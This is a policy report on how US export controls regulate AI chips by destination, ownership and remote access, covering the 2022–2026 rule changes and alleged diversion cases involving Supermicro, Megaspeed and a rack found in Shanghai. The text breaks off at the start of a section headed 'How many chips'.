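# Regulating AI compute by shipping address, hardware identity or ownership

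## The assumption that a chip's address tells a regulator who uses it

Export controls are government rules on which goods may be sent to which countries and who there may have them. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, with China as the main concern. These controls have mostly used the shipping address as their starting point. A seller needed government permission to send the chips to Shanghai, but for years usually did not need it to send the same chips to Kuala Lumpur. This approach makes sense only if an address is good evidence of who will use the chips and under whose authority.

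### Chips, data centres and rented computing power

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Training the model means adjusting those numbers until its outputs are good, and running it means using them to produce an output. Both consist mainly of multiplying and adding numbers, trillions of times over. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip does thousands. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed for computer graphics. The American companies Nvidia and AMD sell the best-known ones. *AI compute* is the processing capacity of AI chips.

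US rules measure a chip's capacity by its *total processing performance* (TPP). National Law Review (2026) gives the definition as twice the chip's peak multiply-accumulate rate, times the bit length of the operation:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bits per number)

A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The factor of two is there because the multiplication and the addition are counted separately. Nvidia's H100 chip has a TPP of 15,832, which corresponds to about 990 trillion steps a second on 8-bit numbers. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. *Aggregate TPP* is the sum over a group of chips. TPP and aggregate TPP both measure maximum performance, so an idle chip has the same TPP as a busy one.

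Large models need many chips working together. Manufacturers mount the chips in servers, which are computers that take their instructions over a network. A server with eight H100s has a combined TPP of roughly 127,000, and one of Nvidia's racks, a cabinet holding 72 B200s, has about 2.6 million. A data centre is a building full of such racks, with the power supply, cooling and network connections they need.

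People can use a server from anywhere with a good connection, because only data goes in and out of it. In cloud computing, the owner of a data centre rents out time on its machines, and customers send in programs and data and get results back. Lawyers call this *remote access* when the customer could not freely buy the chips. The term has no official definition, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026) describes its general meaning as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity there.

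### Why the chips need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of civilian goods with possible military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) set out its reasons for controlling AI chips in a rule that revised the first controls of October 2022. Advanced chips train AI models, and the models can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. China, on the agency's account, wants the chips in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation to the list. This is an interim final rule, one that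 takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments on it, and it has been in force since 19 November 2026. (Its text has "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order on terminology. The chips are the same.)

In all of this reasoning, the danger comes from what someone might do with a chip, such as design missiles. But export controls apply to the movement of goods, so the regulator needs some way to infer a chip's use from its movement.

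The legal instrument is a licence requirement, under which a seller must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before shipping. BIS may approve, refuse, or approve with conditions, and the outcome depends heavily on its review policy. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial, which makes refusal likely, for some countries and a presumption of approval for most others. The review policy can change while the licence requirement stays in place. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) moved China-bound chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

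The countries that matter most here are the 22 in *Country Group D:5*, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. They include China, Russia and Iran; Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data* (2026) also names Belarus, Cuba and North Korea, among others. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) points out that China includes Hong Kong for these purposes. Macau is not on the list, but the advanced chip rules treat it the same way, so they repeatedly use the phrase "Macau or Country Group D:5".

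### Movements and parties

The EAR distinguish three ways a controlled item can change hands or places. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an *export*, for goods, as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. A *reexport*, under *§ 734.14 Reexport*, is a shipment from one foreign country to another. Countries that an item only passes through do not count in either case, so a crate shipped from the United States to Kuala Lumpur via Dubai is an export to Malaysia. A *transfer (in-country)*, under *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*, is a change in the end use or end user of an item within one foreign country, such as when a Malaysian company sells a server to another company in Malaysia.

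An item of US origin remains subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) however many times its owners resell it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items*. The EAR also cover some goods made abroad with US technology. A foreign company that breaks the reexport rules risks civil penalties and can lose its eligibility to receive US exports.

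The Bureau of Industry and Security distinguishes between several parties to a licence application. The purchaser enters into the deal. An intermediate consignee, such as a forwarding agent, takes possession of the goods only to pass them on. The *ultimate consignee* is the principal party abroad who receives the goods, and the *end user* is the party who receives and ultimately uses them. One company can fill several of these roles, as when a bakery orders an oven and is the purchaser, ultimate consignee and end user.

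When a buyer resells a chip, the original recipient is no longer the user. The Census Bureau's *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee?* (2023), which advises American exporters, describes a foreign distributor that will not tell the seller who its customers are, for fear of losing them to a competitor. The seller shows due diligence by asking, but has no guarantee of an answer. Even though neither party is doing anything wrong, the seller knows the goods' next destination but not their final one.

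### From address to use

A regulator who controls chips by destination, in the hope of controlling what people do with them, relies on an argument like this:

1. A chip stays where the seller shipped it.
2. People use its computing power in the place where the chip is.
3. Whoever uses it there answers to the authorities of that place.

Therefore a rule about destinations is a rule about use.

This argument is a reconstruction, and no regulation contains it in this form. But a list of countries can substitute for a list of users only if something close to it is true. The argument goes from the shipping address to the chip's location, then to the user's location, and then to the government with power over the user. If every step holds, a licensing officer who doesn't know any user's name can still keep chips away from everyone the Chinese government can compel to help it by refusing shipments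 to China, and can leave them with people whom Malaysian courts and police can reach by allowing shipments to Malaysia.

A machine tool's address usually tells a regulator who uses it. A computer-controlled milling machine, which cuts metal parts to very fine tolerances, weighs several tonnes. Its owner bolts it to a prepared floor, technicians level and calibrate it there, and moving it means doing that work again. Somebody has to be on site, at least to load the metal and take away the finished parts, and that person lives nearby and is subject to local law. If a foreign army wants the parts, someone has to ship them across a border, where customs officers get a second chance to inspect. A determined buyer can get around all of these obstacles, for example by setting up a front company or secretly moving the machine, but doing so takes effort and tends to leave traces.

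An AI chip shares few of these properties. One person can carry a server's worth of chips to a car, and they work equally well in any building with enough power and cooling, so a chip may not stay where the seller shipped it (*diversion*). A chip's output is data, which travels by cable without passing through customs, so the user may be in a different country from the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now treats this second point as a premise of policy. Its press release for the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers to advances in cloud computing that make it "increasingly possible" to use American computing power remotely, including through data centres outside the restricted countries.

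Even a user in the same country as the chip may answer to more than the local authorities. A foreign company's subsidiary in Malaysia is subject to Malaysian law, but it also takes instructions from its parent, which answers to its own government. An address in Malaysia identifies only the Malaysian authorities. The 2023 rule already accounted for this by withholding the presumption of approval where the recipient or its *ultimate parent* (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) had its headquarters in Macau or a Group D:5 country.

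### An invented case

Suppose an American company designs an AI chip and a factory in Taiwan makes it. A company in Singapore buys the chip and installs it in a data centre it runs in Malaysia. It rents the computing power to a firm whose parent is in Shanghai. The firm's engineers log in over the internet from wherever they are.

Everyone in the story fills in the forms truthfully, and the chip never leaves Malaysia after it arrives. It may never have been in the United States. If the EAR cover it, as they cover some foreign-made products of US technology, shipping it from Taiwan to Malaysia is a reexport. The Singapore company is the purchaser, and presumably the ultimate consignee as well. The end user is harder to identify, because the definition requires someone who both receives the item and ultimately uses it. The Singapore company receives the chip, but most of the use is by its customer,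 which never receives it. The definition dates from 2000 and works much better for equipment such as an oven or a milling machine, which is usually used by whoever receives it.

The address on the shipping papers is correct, then, but it reveals rather little. A regulator hopes to use it to answer five different questions.

| Question | A milling machine in a factory | The chip in the invented case |
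|---|---|---|
| Where is it? | At the factory | In a data centre in Malaysia |
| Which one is it? | The one with this serial plate, bolted to this floor | One of many identical chips in the building |
| Who owns it? | Usually the factory's owner | The Singapore company |
| Who uses it? | The factory's staff | A firm with a parent in Shanghai |
| For what? | The parts that the factory makes | The seller cannot tell from the order |

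For the milling machine, one visit to the factory would largely answer all five questions. For the chip, a visit to the data centre would confirm the country and perhaps the owner. Identifying the chip takes more work, because an inspector who counts a thousand chips at the right address has not shown that they are the thousand the seller sent. The owner, user and purpose can also change without the chips moving, and so without a new shipping document. The Singapore company can sell its data centre, or the tenant's contract can run out and another firm can take over the same machines. The same tenant can finish training a model for an online shop on Monday and start work for a defence ministry on Tuesday.

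### Facts to which a rule can attach

A rule has to attach its duties to some fact about the chip, its owner or its user, called the rule's *anchor*. The traditional anchor is the chip's destination, in the invented case Malaysia, which determines whether the seller needs a licence. A rule can instead attach to the party that receives the computing power, here the tenant, as the November 2026 rule does for large amounts of compute. It can attach to ownership, which leads from the tenant to its ultimate parent in Shanghai, or further to the *beneficial owner*, the natural person who finally owns or controls the company. It can attach to the chip's *device identity*, usually a secret key inside the chip that distinguishes it from every other chip of its kind. It can also attach to a measured location, so that the holder has to show by a technical test where the chip is now, regardless of the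 destination on its shipping papers. Finally, the *host country*, where the data centre stands, can attach its own duties to the building and the company that runs it, which in this case makes the regulator Malaysian rather than American.

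## What a destination decides in export law, and what it does not

Export lawyers distinguish *jurisdiction*, which is whether US law applies to an item at all, from *licensing*, which is whether a particular shipment of that item needs the government's permission. Jurisdiction depends mostly on what the item is and how it was made, while the destination matters mainly for licensing. The two are easy to confuse because the rules for both include lists of countries.

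A dealer in California can ship an H100 to an ordinary German laboratory in Munich without a licence, because Germany is on none of the lists that require one. The chip remains subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) after the sale, so the laboratory would need the US government's permission to resell it to a firm in Moscow, even though the laboratory is German and owns the chip.

Export control authority applies to items, so it has traditionally not covered activities in which no item moves. According to WilmerHale, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that a company selling computing capacity was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for doing so, because it did not ship or transmit anything to the user. A licence could therefore control where a chip went throughout its life without covering its daily use.

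### The foreign direct product rule

Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips at issue, and a chip made there does not count as US-origin merely because an American company designed it. US law instead covers it as a *foreign direct product*, a thing made abroad directly from American technology or software. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that this category can cover an item that contains nothing American and has never been in the United States, if its design, its design software or the equipment that produced it derives from American technology.

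There are several such rules, for different goods. The one for advanced computing is § 734.9(h) of the EAR, and in outline it works like this:

1. **Is the item on the list?** The EAR sort goods by classification number. The most powerful AI chips fall under 3A090.a, a less powerful class under 3A090.b, and computers containing such chips under 4A090. For a data centre chip, a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 is enough for 3A090.a, and the H100 has more than three times that.
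2. **Does it come directly from American technology?** It does if someone made it with technology or software of certain listed kinds that is itself subject to the EAR. It also does if it comes from a plant, or a major piece of plant equipment, that is a product of such technology.
3. **Is it going somewhere within the rule's reach?** The reach is now the whole world, so every destination qualifies.

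If all three answers are yes, the item is subject to the EAR. Whether it needs a licence depends on other provisions, mainly § 742.6 for destinations and part 744 for end uses and end users.

The chip in the invented case, made in Taiwan for a data centre in Malaysia, passes all three steps. It is powerful enough to be on the list, its design is American technology, and the destination step covers every country, including Malaysia. So the United States has jurisdiction.

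The third step used to be much narrower, and the destination decided whether US law applied as well as whether a licence was necessary. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the rule to three groups of countries, none of which included Malaysia. The rule applied worldwide only to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). That wording would not have covered the hypothetical chip unless the tenant, rather than the Singapore company, counted as its recipient.

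The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced the worldwide reach. BIS rescinded most of that rule in November 2026 but kept this provision. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that BIS kept it so that advanced computing items would stay within its jurisdiction after a manufacturer has built them into foreign products.

### The de minimis rule

A different test applies when a foreign manufacturer puts American parts into its own product. It would be odd if one American screw brought a whole Malaysian machine under US law, so the EAR disregard small amounts of American content. This is the *de minimis* rule, and its central calculation is a fraction:

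US share = value of controlled US-origin parts ÷ value of the finished product

Only *controlled* parts count, meaning those that would need a licence if shipped on their own to the same destination. For most destinations, the product is subject to the EAR if their share exceeds 25 per cent. For a few, such as Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10 per cent, and for certain sensitive items there is no allowance. The destination therefore determines both which parts count and what the limit is.

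Suppose a foreign manufacturer builds a server worth $300,000 around American-made chips worth $240,000, and suppose that the chips need a licence for the place where the server is going. The share is 80 per cent, and the server is subject to the EAR. If one such chip, worth $30,000, goes into a medical scanner worth $2 million, the share is 1.5 per cent and the scanner escapes under this test. (The prices are made up.)

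This fraction does not affect the outcome in the invented case. The chip on its own may contain no American parts, in which case its US share is zero. But an item that passes the de minimis test can still fall under US jurisdiction through the separate foreign direct product rule, so relying on the de minimis calculation alone would give the wrong answer here.

The November 2026 rule also removes the de minimis exception for certain data centres serving companies from Macau and Group D:5. Morrison Foerster call this a "see-through" provision because it applies to covered chips even when they are inside a foreign-made machine. The provision applies when the party sending the machine on has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, which in export law includes having reason to know.

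### How the list of destinations grew

Once an item is subject to the EAR, its destination affects which rules apply. BIS groups countries of concern by reason, with D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for arms embargoes. A country can be in several of these groups. Countries in groups A:5 and A:6 get easier treatment.

Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors* (2023) describes the October 2022 controls as aimed primarily at China and Macau. Within a year BIS had seen Chinese entities use third countries to divert restricted items or get access to them, and in October 2023 it changed those controls in two ways.

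The list of destinations for which a seller needed a licence grew to include all those in Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, except any also in A:5 or A:6. Mondaq's list of the places covered has 45 names, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, but not Malaysia or Singapore.

The other change was a headquarters test. A seller needed a licence to ship the strongest chips anywhere outside the United States if they were for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a D:5 country. A shipment to the Frankfurt branch of a Shanghai company therefore required a licence, even though a shipment to a German company on the same street did not.

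The longer list was a makeshift, assembled from country groups that already existed for other purposes. Group D:4 concerns missiles, so a country's presence in it is better evidence of how far Washington trusts it with rocket parts than of whether its traders resell computer chips to China. The headquarters test addressed the problem more directly, but it abandons the destination principle, because it treats the same place differently depending on who is there.

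### A licence requirement for the whole world

Adding countries to a list of restricted destinations still leaves exports to unlisted countries unrestricted. The "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", published on 15 January 2025 in the last week of the Biden administration, dealt with this by requiring a licence for the most powerful chips everywhere and then relaxing that requirement for certain countries.

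The result was three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could obtain chips almost freely. Macau and the D:5 countries faced refusal, as before. Every other country was in the middle tier and had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A single buyer in the middle tier could take up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without drawing on its country's quota. Large data centre operators could get a standing authorisation outside the quotas if they accepted security conditions and limits on where they put their computing power. An operator from a partner country, for instance, could place no more than 7 per cent of its total in any one middle-tier country.

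Chip sellers and cloud companies, notably Nvidia and Oracle, objected strongly that the government had written a very complicated rule with little consultation. Their main argument was that a country that could not buy enough American chips would buy Chinese ones, and American companies would lose both the sale and the influence that comes with being the supplier. A member of Congress had already put this argument to the Bureau of Industry and Security in comments on the 2022 controls, on behalf of a constituent who expected foreign products, some of them Chinese, to fill the gap. The agency answered that it shared the concern about unilateral controls. The new rule also drew diplomatic objections, because it placed Poland, Portugal and Switzerland in the middle tier, and their governments disliked being treated as less trustworthy than their neighbours.

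One argument for the tiers was that smugglers can get around any list of restricted countries by moving to one that is not on it, and the regulator learns of the move only after some chips have gone. A quota everywhere limits the loss without anyone having to guess the next route. It also keeps the largest data centres in the United States and partner countries, and gives Washington something to offer in exchange for better security elsewhere. Anthropic, an American AI company, wanted to keep the rule but lower the allowance for single buyers. It argued in April 2025 that a smuggler could stay below the existing allowance, and presumably do so several times under different names.

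Much of this dispute depends on how quickly Chinese manufacturers could supply the middle tier if American ones could not. The rule would have produced some evidence, but BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, that it would not enforce them, so the predictions of lost markets and of fewer diverted chips both remain untested. BIS has since adopted something like the defenders' view on the narrower point that the risk was not confined to the countries on the 2023 list, as its additions of November 2026 show.

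On 8 June 2026, eCFR's *Regional stability* (2026), the government's online text of § 742.6, still required a licence to export the strongest chips to "any destination worldwide". That rule had been abandoned, so anyone relying on the text would have been misled about the law.

This caused confusion about the headquarters test. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* explains that the Diffusion Rule had moved the test for the strongest chips from § 744.23 into the new worldwide paragraph. If BIS was not enforcing that paragraph, the test might no longer apply. BIS replied that it still applied, because the agency was enforcing the part of the paragraph that repeated the 2023 requirement and ignoring the rest.

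### The list since November 2026

The November 2026 rule replaced the worldwide licence requirement with a requirement for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, again excluding countries that are also in A:5 or A:6. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the Bureau of Industry and Security considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The Secretary of Commerce can designate more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

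The table shows how these changes affect the invented chip. It covers only requirements that arise from the Malaysian address, not any that arise from the Shanghai parent.

| Date of rule | Destinations requiring a licence for the strongest chips | Malaysia included? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | China, with Macau | No |
| October 2023 | Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, less A:5 and A:6; Macau | No |
| January 2025 | Every country | On paper; BIS never enforced it |
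| November 2026 | The 2023 groups, the United Arab Emirates and five named countries | Yes |

The chip, the building and the tenant are the same in every row. Only Washington's opinion of Malaysia has changed.

The chance of getting a licence varies widely among the listed destinations. A&O Shearman report a presumption of approval for D:1 and D:4 countries and the United Arab Emirates, and a presumption of denial for Macau and the D:5 countries. Some less powerful chips for China and Macau get case-by-case review. A seller to Riyadh and a seller to Moscow both need a licence, but only the seller to Riyadh can reasonably expect to get one.

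The five-country provision also has a large exclusion for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. A seller needs no licence under the provision for chips meant for these companies, provided that the exporter files monthly reports. If an American cloud company, rather than the Singapore one, ran the Malaysian data centre in the invented case, the same chips could enter the same building without a licence under this provision. If the American company then rented them to the same tenant, any restriction would have to come from the separate controls on who receives the computing power.

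The exclusion for American-owned subsidiaries makes it hard to describe the five-country provision as a judgement about places. If Malaysian warehouses or customs were the whole problem, an American owner's chips would be at risk there too. The exclusion makes sense if an American parent, which BIS can question and fine at home, will keep control of what its subsidiary has. That may well be true, but then the deciding factor is the owner's nationality, and the country identifies where that nationality should matter.

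The list has also become a way to put pressure on governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and they could face consequences such as import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the country groups. A government can now help its companies by policing them better, which it could not easily do when its place depended on missiles.

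### The United Arab Emirates

Law firms disagree about whether the November rule changed anything for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a "new license requirement" for chips going there, with an exception for approved entities. A&O Shearman says the rule covers the UAE only where an earlier rule, from July 2026, already required a licence.

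The text of the earlier rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), supports A&O Shearman. Until July the UAE was in Group D:4, so the ordinary list had covered it since 2023. The July rule moved it from D:4 to A:5 as a reward for close military and commercial ties. That move alone would have freed the UAE from the chip requirement, both because it was no longer in a listed group and because A:5 members are exempt anyway. BIS evidently did not want this. For the less powerful class of chips, it named the UAE in § 742.6. For the most powerful class, it announced that it would keep enforcing the worldwide requirement for the UAE, which was still in the regulations at the time.

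When the worldwide requirement ended in November, the second arrangement lost its legal basis, so the new list had to name the UAE for the duty to continue. Holland & Knight are right that the wording is new, but a seller in Dubai has the same duty as before.

This provision requires no licence when the ultimate consignee and all end users are on an approved list. The list, published in the Federal Register, includes the UAE's government agencies, but not its state-owned corporations, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. It also includes two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply to keep their approval.

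In effect, exporters to the UAE now have to check whether a company is on the approved list. Approval does not override the requirements in part 744, which depend on who will use an item and what they will use it for, so an approved company can still need a licence for certain customers.

### One sale, several addresses

All of this assumes that a sale has one destination, but a sale of AI chips commonly has at least four addresses: where the seller sends the bill, where the goods go first, where someone installs them, and where the buyer has its headquarters. In the invented case, the bill goes to Singapore, where the buyer has its headquarters, and the machines end up in Malaysia. The chips may well go first to a third place, since manufacturers often send them to a company that builds them into servers. The parent company of the buyer's tenant is in Shanghai.

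Under § 742.6, the destination is where the item is going, regardless of the billing address. If the Singapore company had its servers delivered to Osaka, the Singapore invoice would not by itself bring the sale under the five-country provision. The UAE rule makes a similar distinction. According to the Federal Register text, its licence exception for approved recipients requires approval for the ultimate consignee and the end users but not for the purchaser. Other provisions do depend on the purchaser, including the control on chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, so the invoice can still matter.

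The billing address for a sale can differ from the shipping address. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia sorted revenue by the customer's billing location, and Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of the total, about $23.7 billion out of $130.5 billion. Shipments to Singapore, however, came to less than 2 per cent of revenue, or under $2.6 billion. Nvidia explained that customers use Singapore to centralise invoicing and that the products almost always go elsewhere.

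Most of the chips counted in the larger figure never went to Singapore, so it does not show that huge numbers were passing through there on their way to China, as some commentators had thought. The smaller figure does not show that few chips reached China, because it records only where Nvidia delivered them, and chips delivered to Taiwan or Malaysia can be sent on afterwards.

Sorting sales by the customer's headquarters changes the totals again. In August 2025 Nvidia reported that more than 99 per cent of the data centre computing revenue it had billed to Singapore in the latest quarter was for customers based in the United States. Listing those sales under the customers' home country would remove almost all of that revenue from Singapore's total, without any change in where the chips went. Anyone comparing Nvidia's figures for Singapore across years therefore has to check which address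 each table uses, to avoid mistaking a new accounting method for a shift in trade.

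## Diversion: when the chip does not stay where it was sent

The seller or the buyer declares a chip's destination before the chip arrives, and both want the sale to go through. The declaration is usually true, but they make it only once, while an AI chip stays useful for years. A regulator who relies on it later is assuming that nobody lied at the start and that nobody has moved the chip since.

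An export declaration can be false when it is signed, or it can be true then and go out of date later. For example, a trader might order servers for Kuala Lumpur while planning to send them to Shenzhen. Or an honest data centre in Kuala Lumpur might go bankrupt, and the liquidator might sell its servers to a dealer who sends them to Shenzhen. Both are cases of diversion, and in both the export papers still list an address in Kuala Lumpur.

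A carrier's delivery receipt is better evidence than a declaration because the carrier has less at stake, but like a declaration, it shows where the goods were on only one day. That is enough for a milling machine, but chips have to be checked in person after delivery.

### Charges in the United States and Singapore

Criminal charges give some idea of how the paperwork for a shipment of chips can differ from what actually happened to them, though the charges remain allegations until a court rules on them.

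In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server manufacturer, along with the company's general manager in Taiwan and an outside fixer. They allegedly conspired to smuggle Nvidia chips worth about $2.5 billion to China (Gerut, 2026). Broadband Breakfast's *3 Men Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle U.S. AI to China* (2026) reports that the servers were assembled in the United States and dates the alleged conduct to 2024 and 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that when the court unsealed the indictment on 19 March, the authorities had arrested the co-founder and the fixer, but the Taiwan manager was a fugitive. Supermicro has said that it is cooperating with law enforcement. Because conspiracy charges concern what people agreed to do, the $2.5 billion describes the alleged plan and may be more than the value of what reached China.

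An earlier indictment, from November 2025, concerns alleged smuggling to China through third countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, according to a House of Representatives committee statement carried by Asianet Newsable. The statement gives no quantities or values. Sellers generally didn't need a licence at that time to ship chips to either country, so a false address there would have removed the need to apply to BIS for one. By mid-November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

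Singapore does not enforce another country's unilateral export controls, so sending a chip to China in breach of American rules is not in itself a crime in Singapore, but lying to a supplier can be. On 27 February 2025 prosecutors charged three people with fraud by false representation over purchases of servers, and on 2 April 2026 they charged a fourth, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). In July 2026 prosecutors brought further charges against all four and charged four companies. By then the police had seized, or barred the owners from disposing of, more than $56 million in assets (presumably Singapore dollars). The offences carry up to 20 years in prison.

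A Singapore court can convict someone of lying about servers without deciding where the servers ended up. It can also acquit someone because prosecutors didn't prove that person lied, even if the servers are in China. The number of convictions would therefore be a poor measure of how many chips were diverted, even if every trial were fair and quick.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Shilov, relaying a New York Times investigation in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, reports that it grew out of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company that set up an offshore unit in 2023, and that Megaspeed spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia's chips. Authorities in Singapore and the United States are investigating whether some of its equipment went on to China.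 As of early December 2026, neither had announced charges against the company, which says its business is lawful and it complies with US export restrictions.

Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025 over possible false declarations, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then left Malaysia for somewhere else, contrary to what the companies had declared.

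The declarations could not settle this because their accuracy was in dispute. The police needed records from the countries where the servers' journey began and ended, and they asked the United States for help getting information from Supermicro, which had supplied servers. Singapore raised this with US officials in July 2025 and has repeated the request several times since September 2025. By November 2026 it had received little in response. Although the police had full powers at the declared address, they could not trace the servers without a foreign company's records.

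In February 2026 the Singapore police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company, and issued her a stern warning. Singapore barred her from returning and is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Malaysia is also investigating whether chips left the country after arriving there, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.

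The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. On 25 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, so nobody may supply them with items subject to the EAR without a licence, which BIS will presumptively refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the stated ground, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. The rule contains no finding that any diversion took place. One of the seven is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which calls the listing a mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

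Figures that Bloomberg published in November 2026 have shaped the public case against Megaspeed. LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes a discrepancy of about 50,000 chips between Megaspeed's deliveries and what Nvidia had reported to the US authorities. That would be a large diversion if all the chips had gone to China, but the gap could also come from chips in transit or storage, resale within the region, or different ways of counting. The gap alone does not show the cause.

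Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia cut it off, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. If correct, the figure shows that a buyer can still get a product after the manufacturer refuses to sell to it, but not that the chips were later re-exported. Nvidia's list applies only to Nvidia, so until BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List 17 months after the cutoff, the company's name alone did not stop other suppliers from selling to it.

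### A rack in Shanghai

The clearest public evidence of a diverted machine came from a loan application. In November 2026, a Shanghai company offered a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). Sending these chips to China without a US licence has always been illegal. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, Bloomberg found the rack's serial number in the bank's filings, entered it in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, had built it.

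Gigabyte at first declined to say whom it had sold the rack to. On 30 November it said the rack was a licensed sample that had gone to Malaysia in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). If so, the shipping address was correct when the rack left the manufacturer but no longer showed where it was about a year later. Nobody has publicly established how the rack got from Malaysia to Shanghai. The borrower provides services to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had sent the rack to Shanghai.

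One rack in Shanghai is little evidence of how much hardware is diverted, but it refutes an argument about size made by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He told reporters in May 2025 that a Grace Blackwell system weighed nearly two tons and would not fit in a pocket or a backpack, Gill recalls in *Jensen Huang Said Blackwell Racks Wouldn't Fit In A 'Pocket Or Backpack'*. The Shanghai rack weighs more than 1,500 kilograms. A machine that heavy is hard to carry off unnoticed, but commercial freight carriers move heavier things every day, and a customs officer has only the papers to go by unless he opens the crate.

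### What became of Nvidia's denials

Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasts this remark with press reports of vendors openly selling controlled H100s at a market in Shenzhen. By the end of June 2025, Singapore had charged three people, Commerce had asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed, and Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. None of this proved that a chip had reached China, but it is hard to reconcile with Huang's claim that there was no evidence.

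Huang gave up his general denial of smuggling on 3 December 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He still maintains that Nvidia has complied with the export rules, has never knowingly diverted its products, and has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. He said the smuggling happens further down the chain, with "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*).

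That explanation is convenient for Nvidia, but it may well be true. If it is, the shipping address is even less reliable than the denials were. Nvidia knows more about its chips than anyone else does, so if it loses track of them after three sales, a licensing officer with a form from the first sale cannot be expected to do better.

### How many chips

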